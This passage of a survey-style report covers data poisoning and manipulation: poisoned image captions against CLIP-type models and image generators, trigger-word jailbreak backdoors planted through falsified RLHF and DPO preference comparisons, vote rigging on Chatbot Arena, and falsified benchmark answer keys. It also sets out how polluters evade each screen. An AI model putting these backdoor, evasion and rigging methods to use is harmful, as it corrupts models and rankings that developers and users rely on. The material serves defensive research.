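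A polluter who knows the method can also evade it, though this sometimes weakens the attack. When the researchers varied both the wording and the pictures in BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught only 1% of the pollution, but the changes also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. There was no such trade-off with the trigger-word backdoor. Using two alternative wordings cut the share caught from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Success rates for this backdoor varied widely between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

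The results depend heavily on which model supplies the embeddings. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 tests with four other public encoders, keeping the other settings the same. With these encoders, TraceGuard caught an average of 72%, 67%, 63% and 28% of the pollution across the tests, compared with 98.4% with the original encoder. Its fixed thresholds evidently suit the original encoder better than the others. A developer can't easily tell which encoder will work, because the best one differs from attack to attack.

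TraceGuard's results at low pollution rates are hard to reconcile. It caught everything in the main test, where the rate was about 0.3%, but when the researchers varied the amount of BadCLIP++ pollution, it missed all of it at every rate they tried below 5%. It is therefore still unclear how well TraceGuard detects small amounts of pollution, which matter most for backdoors.

### Sparse neighbourhoods

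Local-density detection, which Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025 for backdoors in models like CLIP, flags an example as suspicious if its nearest neighbours are much further away than is normal for that part of the embedding space. Unlike the neighbour tests for class labels, it doesn't check whether the neighbours agree with the example.

Across the 19 settings, the density-based method caught 7.4% of the pollution while flagging 3.8% of the clean data, so it did little better than flagging examples at random. Its best result was catching half of Shadowcast's pollution, and it caught less than 14% in every other setting. Density is little help when the polluted pictures and captions are typical of the dataset, because each then has many close neighbours.

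These figures come from the developers of a rival method. In their tests, local density detected only 4.8% of the poisoned examples in a simple backdoor attack with a visible patch, the kind of attack it was designed to detect, so its low average may partly reflect how they ran it.

### Giving each picture a different caption

A developer can also leave the polluted pairs in the dataset and separate the pictures from their captions during training. In some rounds of training, RoCLIP, a method from 2023, replaces a picture's own caption with the one most similar to the picture from a large pool of other pictures' captions. If a picture of a cat has the false caption "basketball", RoCLIP will probably replace it with a better match, such as "a kitten on a chair".

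RoCLIP compares one embedding for the whole picture with one for the whole caption, which can hide a mismatch in the details. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compare parts instead. Their method, OTCCLIP, divides the picture into patches and the caption into words or parts of words. The cost C of matching a patch with a word is 1 minus their similarity. The program then looks for the cheapest way to match all the patches with all the words,

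cost = min Σ T_uv · C_uv,

where T_uv is how much of patch u it assigns to word v. Every patch and every word has a fixed weight that the program has to use up. For a picture of a dog on a beach, the caption "a dog on the sand" has a low cost because each part of the picture has a word that fits it. The caption "a dog in the snow" costs more because the patches of sand have no good match. OTCCLIP gives each picture the cheapest caption from a pool of 10,000.

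The researchers trained small models from scratch on polluted data. The table gives the attack's success rate on COCO and on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. SAFECLIP, the third method, matches pictures with captions only for the pairs it classifies as safe.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | RoCLIP | SAFECLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pictures, COCO | 68.8% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
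| Chosen pictures, Conceptual Captions | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Faint backdoor, COCO | 92.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Faint backdoor, Conceptual Captions | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The success rates on chosen pictures are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests there were 16 pictures and that the attack still worked on one of them in COCO.

OTCCLIP did not make the models worse at ordinary tasks. Their average accuracy on ten image-recognition tests, without further training, was 13.1%, compared with 10.4% for undefended models. Both scores are low because the models were small, and the results may not carry over to training on billions of pairs. Matching patches with words also takes much more computation than comparing two embeddings. A picture of a rare subject may have no suitable caption among the 10,000, and then the model learns a wrong one.

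Re-matching images and captions can work against attacks that deletion fails to stop. Li and colleagues tested RoCLIP against ToxicTextCLIP, the attack that survived TraceGuard. RoCLIP cut the attack's success rate by 93 percentage points, but it also lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 18 points, and by 59 in another setting. Li and colleagues did not test OTCCLIP.

### Having a model write the captions

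The most thorough way to remove false captions is to replace all the original text with machine-written captions, so that a picture of a cat with the alt text "dog" gets a caption about a cat. Developers adopted these captions mainly to improve image generators.

Wu and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 13 image generators released between 2022 and late 2024. For three, it had no usable information about the training captions. Of the other ten, the two oldest used captions from the web. The remaining eight, starting with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, used machine-written captions. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, and the other developers used publicly downloadable ones.

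Machine captions defeat the simplest kind of pollution, but they discard true information that isn't visible in the picture, such as the name of the painter or the town. They don't stop Nightshade, as its developers showed in a test with BLIP. They also concentrate the risk, because a polluter who can fool one popular captioning model can affect every generator trained on its captions.

### Making the captioner write the false caption

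A captioning model turns a picture into an embedding and then writes a description from that embedding. Very small changes to many pixels can move the embedding towards that of a different picture. A person still sees a statue, for example, but the captioner writes a fluent and detailed description of a cat. The dataset then contains a false caption, just as if someone had written it by hand. Wu and colleagues call this adversarial mislabelling.

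An attempt counted as successful if the caption named the false subject, did not name the real one, and matched a picture of the false subject better. The attacker had a copy of the captioning model in some tests but not in others. The ranges in the table come from two collections of pictures.

| Captioning model | Attacker has a copy | Attacker has no copy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (public) | 73–89% | 73% |
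| BLIP-3 (public) | 71–93% | 81% |
| CogVLM (public) | 72–91% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | not tested | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | not tested | 45% |

The tests without a copy used only the four pairs of subjects that had been easiest to confuse in the earlier tests, so the rates for other subjects may well be lower.

The researchers measured the effect on image generators by updating Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, including 125 false ones for each of 25 concepts. With captions from CogVLM, the updated model failed to produce the requested subject 95% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. The failure rate was 94% for Stable Diffusion XL and 99% for FLUX, a newer generator. With only 25 false pairs per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 58% of the time. False descriptions from the commercial captioners led to failure rates of 82% for Microsoft's and 73% for Google's.

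These tests favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers used only pictures that had already fooled the captioner, so the paper's headline figure of "over 73%" for commercial systems measures how often the generator failed, not how often the captioner was wrong. The false pairs also made up a quarter of the update. In a harder test, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, of which 2.5% were false. The model failed 97% of the time on the attacked concepts. This is strong evidence that the attack can work at a lower concentration of false pairs, although each concept still had 500 of them.

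### Defending the captioner

The easiest defence is to degrade each picture slightly before captioning it, which can destroy the tiny changes that mislead the captioning model. The developer then trains on the original picture with the new caption. Wu and colleagues tested three versions of this defence on the four most vulnerable pairs of subjects, first against the ordinary attack and then against one designed to survive JPEG compression.

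| Treatment before captioning | False captions, ordinary attack | False captions, adapted attack | Generator failures, ordinary attack | Generator failures, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression stopped the ordinary attack completely but hardly affected the adapted one. The adapted attack also did better against blur and noise, although its designers had not prepared it for them.

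The developer can also filter the finished pairs. At a false positive rate of 5%, a check on picture quality caught 6% of the false pairs and a check on caption quality caught 1%, because the pictures looked normal and the captions were well written. A filter based on training loss caught 45%. The similarity filter caught all of them, because CLIP could detect that a statue did not match a caption about a cat. But the similarity filter caught only 6% when the polluter took it into account, and only 13% of the pictures designed to fool unfamiliar captioners. The researchers had designed those pictures to mislead several versions of CLIP, which probably explains why most of them passed a filter based on CLIP.

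A more powerful defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to reconstruct it. It reduced the adapted attack's success against the captioner to 1.7%. However, the reconstruction lost so much detail that captions of clean pictures became worse. Their average similarity to the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the dataset would have dropped below 0.2, which Wu and colleagues give as a common cut-off. A generator trained on these captions left out requested objects and mixed others together.

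DiffPure is also slow. Processing 50,000 pictures would take more than 26 days on one older graphics processor. At that speed, the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 850 years, so a developer would need thousands of processors to finish within a few months.

Using several captioning models helps only if the developer combines their captions carefully. Nvidia's SANA generator used captions from several models and favored those that CLIP rated as closer to the picture. Wu and colleagues copied this arrangement with three models. When they always took the highest-rated caption, the adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time, because the polluter had designed the picture to score well with CLIP. When they made the choice more random, the success rate fell to 38%, but the generator still failed on 60% of requests for the attacked concepts.

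A developer could instead discard any picture that the models describe as different things. Wu and colleagues did not test this method. It should work best when the polluter has prepared the picture for only one of the models. It would be weaker against pictures designed to fool many captioners, since those misled LLaVA and BLIP-3 in most attempts. It would also delete untampered but unusual pictures that the models describe differently.

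The owner of a commercial captioner can watch for customers who seem to be testing altered pictures. Existing detectors look for thousands of similar requests, but this attack needs only about five per picture. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to Google and Microsoft before publication, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact. The researchers have released their code for attacking the public captioners and said in 2025 that they were developing a version for artists, called Hemlock.

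## Screening votes and preference comparisons

Developers train language models on people's votes for the better of two chatbot replies, and public leaderboards use such votes to rank finished models. Because honest people prefer different replies, a screen cannot check a vote against a fact the way it can check a caption against its picture. It mostly has to compare votes with other votes.

### From votes to scores

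Both uses rest on the Bradley-Terry model, as Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) point out in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. It gives each competitor a score θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. A program chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to Elo points, a scale from chess:

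P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400)).

With only two models, the gap in Elo points is 400 · log10(A's wins / B's wins). Suppose A and B have 500 wins each, so the gap is zero, and somebody plants 100 votes for A. The gap becomes 400 · log10(600/500), or about 32 points. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the planted votes were honest, runs from about 11 to 52 points, so A's lead looks genuine. If each model had started with 5,000 wins, the same 100 votes would have created a gap of only about 3 points.

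A real leaderboard fits all its models' scores together, so votes on one pair affect the others. If A has won 60% of its comparisons with a third model, C, those results pull A's score toward about 70 points above C's. Planted votes for C over other models therefore raise A's score too.

For training, developers fit a reward model, which is a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score r. The loss for each comparison is

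loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) ].

If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the label raises the loss to 2.13 and makes training push the scores in the opposite direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies a similar formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model.

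### False comparisons in training

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) were among the first to measure the effects of false comparisons. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to simulate an annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each with a trigger word and marks the more harmful reply as better. The table shows how often a seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless reply higher.

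| Comparisons falsified | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 false comparisons (0.5%), the reward model already scored the harmful reply higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

The backdoor did not pass easily from the reward model to the chatbot. The transfer took about 5% false comparisons, or roughly 2,100, although 3% was enough when the second stage of training lasted twice as long or the attack covered only one topic. The annotator can't choose or label the replies the chatbot writes during that stage. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already has to tolerate honest disagreement. Their experiment assumed that both stages used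 the same prompts and that nobody checked the annotators' work.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 open language models with DPO. In one attack, they altered 3% of the comparisons by inserting a name such as "Tesla" into the preferred reply and adding a trigger question, "What do you think?", to the prompt. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the share of replies containing the name by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. In another attack, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 5% of comparisons. The trigger then lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but their honesty scores by less than 12. Larger models were not consistently safer.

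Fu and colleagues concluded that even a minimal amount of pollution can substantially change a model, but their own measurements suggest that this depends on the trigger. For Llama 3 8B and "Tesla", they fitted the curve

ln(frequency) = 143.37 · (polluted share) − 7.41.

The resulting frequency is 0.06% with no pollution, 0.25% when 1% of comparisons are polluted, and 4.5% when 3% are. With "energy saving mode" as the trigger instead, 3% pollution raised the frequency by 94 percentage points. That phrase rarely occurs in ordinary prompts, which probably makes it more effective and easier for a text filter to find.

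In other results, the amount of pollution needed also depends on the polluter's goal and what they control. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment that planted a backdoor through DPO with 0.5% of the data and another that manipulated models by flipping a carefully selected 0.3% of labels. By contrast, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that a polluter who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them.

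*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10% of the comparisons were polluted to make models express unrequested negative opinions about AI when the subject came up. The models did so more often, though the behaviour carried over only partly to new prompts. Their benchmark scores still improved, so a developer who judged the dataset by those scores would have kept it.

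Some newer training methods need no outside comparisons. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, can score a model's own answers with a fixed rule, so annotators have no comparisons to falsify. But this requires answers that a rule can check, such as sums, and few rules can be used to judge which of two condolence letters is better.

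### Using a reward model as a screen

A developer can train a reward model and flag every comparison in which it scores the rejected reply higher. This method also flags many honest labels. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model trained on unpolluted data scored the rejected reply higher in about 27% of honestly labeled comparisons. If it were equally accurate on comparisons whose labels a polluter had flipped, it would catch about 73% of them. But if 1% of all labels were flipped, only about 2.7% of the flagged comparisons would be polluted.

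*The Alignment Illusion* tested such screens on preference pairs for image generators, in which the polluter had subtly altered the pictures. Two scores based on the reward model had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.67, and caught 3.0% and 1.1% of the polluted pairs at a 1% false positive rate. The best screen measured how far the preferred picture's embedding lay from those of clean pictures. It had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 6.4% of the polluted pairs at the same false positive rate. Plain label flips might be easier to find than pictures designed to mislead a reward model.

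A reward model trained on the suspect labels is even less reliable for checking them. With 5% of comparisons falsified, Rando and Tramèr's model scored the harmful reply higher on 72% of test prompts with the trigger, so checking with it would have missed most false labels of this kind. Dey and Islam found the same problem in classifiers trained on false image labels. The developer can avoid this problem by checking each annotator's labels with a reward model trained only on other annotators' labels.

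Counting disagreements by annotator or by phrase is more informative than judging single comparisons. If the reward model disagrees with 27% of honest labels, it will disagree with about 32% of the labels from someone who flips a tenth of them. That difference would reach three standard errors after roughly 840 comparisons. A rare trigger phrase takes far fewer comparisons to detect. If every prompt containing it has a flipped label, the disagreement rate for those prompts is 73%, which is conspicuous after a few dozen. A common phrase such as "What do you think?" also appears in prompts with honest labels, which lower the rate.

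### Planted votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, hides the names of the two models being compared until the user has voted, so someone who wants to promote one model has to recognise its replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models and found that a program using simple word counts could do this. With well-chosen prompts, it could tell whether a reply came from a given model with over 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

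They then simulated planted votes on a copy of the site's records, which contained about 1.7 million votes. An interaction is one prompt, whether or not the manipulator votes afterwards.

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The manipulator needs so many interactions because the site picks the models at random, and a given model appears in only 1% to 2% of pairs. Because the chosen model appears so rarely, most of the replies that the program attributed to it would come from other models, even at 95% accuracy with a 5% false positive rate.

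*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a manipulator needs fewer interactions if they also vote on pairs without the chosen model, because all the scores are linked. In an idealised simulation where the manipulator knew every model's identity, 20,000 planted votes raised a model by about ten places on average. Voting only on pairs that included the model raised it by four. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes could be enough for a smaller gain.

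Oyarhoseini and colleagues calculated which votes most affected the ranking in a public set of 57,477 votes. Reversing three votes, or adding nine, changed which model ranked first. This mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. A real manipulator also can't choose which pairs the site offers. Across several datasets, replacing the leader took about 13 times as many changes on average when the new leader's confidence interval had to lie entirely above its rival's. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found similarly fragile rankings for vision, web design and search.

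Newer models can also be recognised from their replies. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) gave programs two replies to the same question and had them pick the one from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. On questions from the Arena, a program using word counts was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A language model trained for the task was right 91% to 100% of the time.

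### What the operators changed

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its operators on protections. The site already had bot detection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and it discarded votes when a reply revealed the model's name. By January 2025, the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated voting. They said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) reports that the site also monitored prompts for signs of coordinated voting.

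In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe two gaps in these protections. They knew of no leaderboard that defends against people who choose prompts that favour one model, or against developers who submit extra models to change the ranking of others. In their simulations on 100,000 votes and 55 models, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised another model by up to 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain to eight places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

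Having many votes also protects a leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues found that raising a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes in their data, and that the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. LMArena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. LMArena's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the one they tested.

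### Screening the voters

Login requirements and rate limits make manipulation more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate its cost as

accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the recognition program.

Without protections, a manipulator needs only one account and spends about $440, nearly all of it on the program. If a site allows 100 interactions per account, the 45,000 interactions in the table require 450 accounts, each perhaps with its own phone number. This limit doesn't stop a manipulator who can pay enough real people, and requiring a login may change which honest users take part.

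A site can also compare each voter's record with the crowd's. The test that Huang and colleagues propose adds up how surprising the votes are:

T = −2 Σ ln P(vote),

where P is the probability of each vote according to the current ratings. The program simulates many honest voters and flags anyone whose T is higher than 99% of theirs. Suppose someone votes on 20 pairs, and in each pair the crowd prefers the same model 70% of the time. An honest voter will choose the less popular model about six times, for a T of 24.4. Someone who chooses it 12 times has a T of 34.6, which only 0.5% of honest voters would reach.

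At a cut-off of 1%, the test flags one honest voter in 100, so most flagged voters will be honest if manipulators are much rarer than one in 100. The test caught simulated manipulators who voted at random when their model was absent, but it missed those who followed the public ranking. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% ordinary votes lowered the detection rate for one attack to 20% and reduced the manipulator's gain by less than 15%.

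Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered ratings to catch manipulators. A manipulator who copies these ratings will make choices that fit them better than the true ones, and the site can look for this pattern. Larger alterations make manipulation easier to detect but the public ranking less accurate.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for improbable agreement, such as a voter whose votes all help the same model. If an honest vote helps a given model half the time, the chance that 20 in a row do so is about one in a million. But a site with 300 models has to check all of them, which raises the chance of a false alarm to as much as one in 3,500 per voter. Comparing accounts with one another is harder than comparing paid annotators. Users write their own prompts and 300 models form 44,850 pairs, so two accounts will seldom have judged the same replies.

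Min and colleagues tested two simpler rules. One discarded the next 200 votes from anyone who gave the same answer many times in a row. Even when the limit was set at 100 repeats, this removed 80% of the gain from manipulators who always abstained when their model was absent. Manipulators could avoid the rule by varying their answers. The other rule discarded any win by a model whose rating gave it less than a 30% chance of winning, regardless of who voted. Planted votes then raised a model by six or seven places instead of about ten. But this rule also distorts honest results, because if a model wins a quarter of its comparisons with a stronger one, all of those wins are deleted and the stronger model appears to win every time.

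### When honest voters look like manipulators

Any screen that relies on the crowd's preferences can mistake an unusual taste for manipulation. Suppose a model wins 30% of its comparisons overall but 80% of those in Hungarian, because it writes the language better than its rivals. A Hungarian user who judges it honestly 20 times will choose it about 16 times. At the crowd's rate of 30%, the chance of at least 16 wins is roughly one in 180,000, so the test would flag this user with high confidence.

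A manipulator can use such differences to avoid detection. Fleisig and colleagues raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th by adding copies of real comparisons in Hungarian. Every copied vote matched what an honest user had preferred, and only the number of Hungarian prompts was unusual. The site can't tell from the votes alone whether a campaign or a new group of Hungarian users produced them. It would need other evidence, such as hundreds of accounts registered on the same day. It could also compare Hungarian voters only with one another, but that requires enough Hungarian votes from before the campaign.

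The same mistake can change what a language model learns. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer blunt criticism of their writing and 20% prefer gentle criticism. A perfect reward model would score the blunt reply 1.39 points higher, which corresponds to an 80% probability that an annotator prefers it. A screen that deleted every label that contradicted the reward model's ranking would remove all the votes for the gentle reply and no others. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would learn that everyone prefers bluntness.

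Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight in the ranking. This limits what a campaign in one language can achieve, but it makes votes in small groups more valuable to a manipulator. If 500 of 100,000 votes are in Hungarian, they normally count for 0.5% of the total. With 40 equally weighted languages, they would count for 2.5%, so each Hungarian vote, honest or planted, would have five times as much influence.

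## How false answer keys and leaked answers distort benchmarks

A benchmark score is the share of a model's answers that match the answer key. Someone can deliberately change the score without changing the model's skill at what the benchmark measures, either by falsifying the key or by leaking the answers into the model's training data before the test.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a model's true accuracy is a, and that a share e of the questions have a wrong key. If the key errors have nothing to do with how hard the questions are, the model can earn points in two ways. Where the key is right, it earns them by answering correctly, which contributes (1 − e)a. Where the key is wrong, it earns them only by making the same mistake as the key. If m is the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key, this contributes e(1 − a)m. The observed score is therefore

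score = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)m.

On a test with four choices and random errors, m is 1/3, because each question has three wrong answers. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.855 + 0.002, or 85.7%.

A perfect model scores only 1 − e. The measured gap between two models also shrinks, to the true gap times 1 − e(1 + m).

| Wrong keys | Perfect model | Model with 90% accuracy | Model with 88% accuracy | Gap |
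|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 95% | 85.7% | 83.8% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 90% | 81.3% | 79.6% | 1.7 points |
| 30% | 70% | 64.0% | 62.8% | 1.2 points |

Random errors in the answer key hide progress near the top of the scale. They can swap the ranks of two closely matched models by chance, but on average they don't change the order unless more than three quarters of the keys are wrong.

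A polluter who chooses which answers to falsify can change the ranking of models with very few errors. Suppose that on 1,000 questions model A gets 900 right and model B gets 880. A must have got at least 20 questions right that B got wrong. On 11 of these, the polluter replaces A's correct answer in the key with B's wrong one. Each change takes a point from A and gives one to B, so B now leads by 891 to 889. Eleven random errors would have cut A's lead from 20 questions to 19.7 on average.

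In general, overturning a lead of g questions takes just over g/2 changes. The polluter has to know how both models answer, which he can find out by running them. The advantage would probably fade with new versions of B, because they would share only some of its mistakes.

### How many errors go unnoticed

Eleven false keys in 1,000 would be hard to notice, because popular benchmarks have contained far more accidental errors for years. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. They flagged suspicious labels with confident learning, then had five Mechanical Turk workers check each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the largest sets. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. The rate was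 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches).

The ImageNet figure was much too low. When experts checked a sample that included unflagged pictures, they found fault with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others. The screen had flagged only about 11% of the pictures, so these rates imply that it had found roughly a quarter of the faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate to nearly 20%. The figure depends on what counts as an error. More than half of the faulty labels on unflagged pictures named an object that was in the picture alongside something else. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted such pictures as correct and got 11.1% from a newer relabelling of the whole set.

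Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the order nearly reversed on just the pictures whose labels the reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, so they matched wrong keys more often, which means m in the formula was higher for them. A difference in m can favour one model even if nobody intended it.

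Three audits from 2026 found higher error rates in much harder benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug report from an open-source project. It uses automated tests instead of an answer key, and the repaired program must pass them. Three software experts had independently reviewed every candidate task before the benchmark's release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention, such as the name of a function, and so rejected correct repairs.

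Those 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, which may also have faults. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in July after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while software agents supervised by a researcher found 200 (27.4%). Some faults raised scores instead of lowering them, because the tests checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. That may help explain how the best models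 reached 80.3% despite so many broken tasks.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written and vetted by mathematicians, had even more errors. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After people checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

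No one has reported that any of these errors was deliberate, and there appears to be no documented case of someone deliberately falsifying a benchmark's answer key. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because auditors look for mistakes, not motives, and a single false key looks the same whether it was deliberate or accidental.

### Questions that strong models answer against the key

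If many good models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may well be wrong. Guo tested this on ImageNet with 66 image classifiers. For 1,892 pictures, every classifier's answer differed from the label. Of those pictures that relabellers could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected in the same way, the figure was 67%.

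Flagging a label only when every model disagrees with it gives good precision but poor recall. Guo's figures imply that the 1,892 pictures contained only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. A single classifier, ResNet-50, disagreed with the labels of a quarter of all the pictures. Only 28% of those labels were wrong, but these errors made up more than 60% of all the wrong labels.

Some developers build a hard benchmark by keeping the questions that current models fail, which are the same questions a screen for wrong labels would flag. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP could not classify in any of 324 crops. Guo reports that 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct label. But scoring models against the corrected classes changed the best model's accuracy by only one percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking.

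*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a similar audit of medical exam questions that twelve language models had answered. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 answer keys without seeing the models' answers and flagged 136. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flag and upheld 125. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models had missed, at least eight models agreed on another answer, and 59 of these questions were among the 125. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the models' ranking. No physician had checked the verdicts, though the flagged questions are public so that clinicians can.

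A screen that flags only questions every model fails would miss all 11 false keys in the earlier example, because B always matches them. It would be better to flag questions where most models disagree with the key. If ten of twelve models gave the same answer as A, this rule would catch the false key even though B matched it.

### Questions that better models fail more often

Exam designers check each question by measuring its discrimination, the correlation between getting it right and doing well on the rest of the exam. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies this measure to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test for language models. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative, meaning some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on those questions.

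Suppose five strong models and five weak ones take a test. On one question, all the strong models answer correctly, along with two of the weak ones. The correlation between being strong and matching the answer key is 0.65. Now somebody replaces the correct answer in the key with a wrong answer that two other weak models gave. No strong model matches it, and the correlation falls to −0.5.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a more precise test. They modelled the chance that a model matches the key as

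P = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the chance changes with ability. L is the chance for the weakest models and U the chance for the strongest. The program fits this curve to each question twice, once with U fixed at 1 and once with U fixed at 0. When U is 1, better models match the key more often. When U is 0, they match it less often. A question becomes suspicious if the second curve fits better, and the program ranks questions by how much better it fits.

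Land and Bikel ran the test on about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Excluding questions of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key was almost as good, at 91.5%, but counting all the models equally gave only 73.5%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from relying on the strongest models, which can be done in a spreadsheet.

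The method needs many models. Precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with the full panel to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. The method also makes mistakes when strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer while weak ones guess. Land and Bikel found this pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They assumed that its expert-checked answer keys were right, but their program still flagged six questions.

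In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) screened nine benchmarks for questions that did not correlate with the others in the same benchmark. Human reviewers then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the screen was most accurate, 84% of these questions were flawed. The flaws included ambiguous questions and grading faults as well as wrong answer keys. In GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic, the grading program had rejected "$7.00" because the key had "$7".

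Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model review 100 GSM8K questions and reported that it identified faulty ones with 98% precision. About 30 of the 100 questions were faulty, but 93% of the faults concerned grading, and only about one question had a wrong key. The result therefore shows almost nothing about how well a model detects wrong keys.

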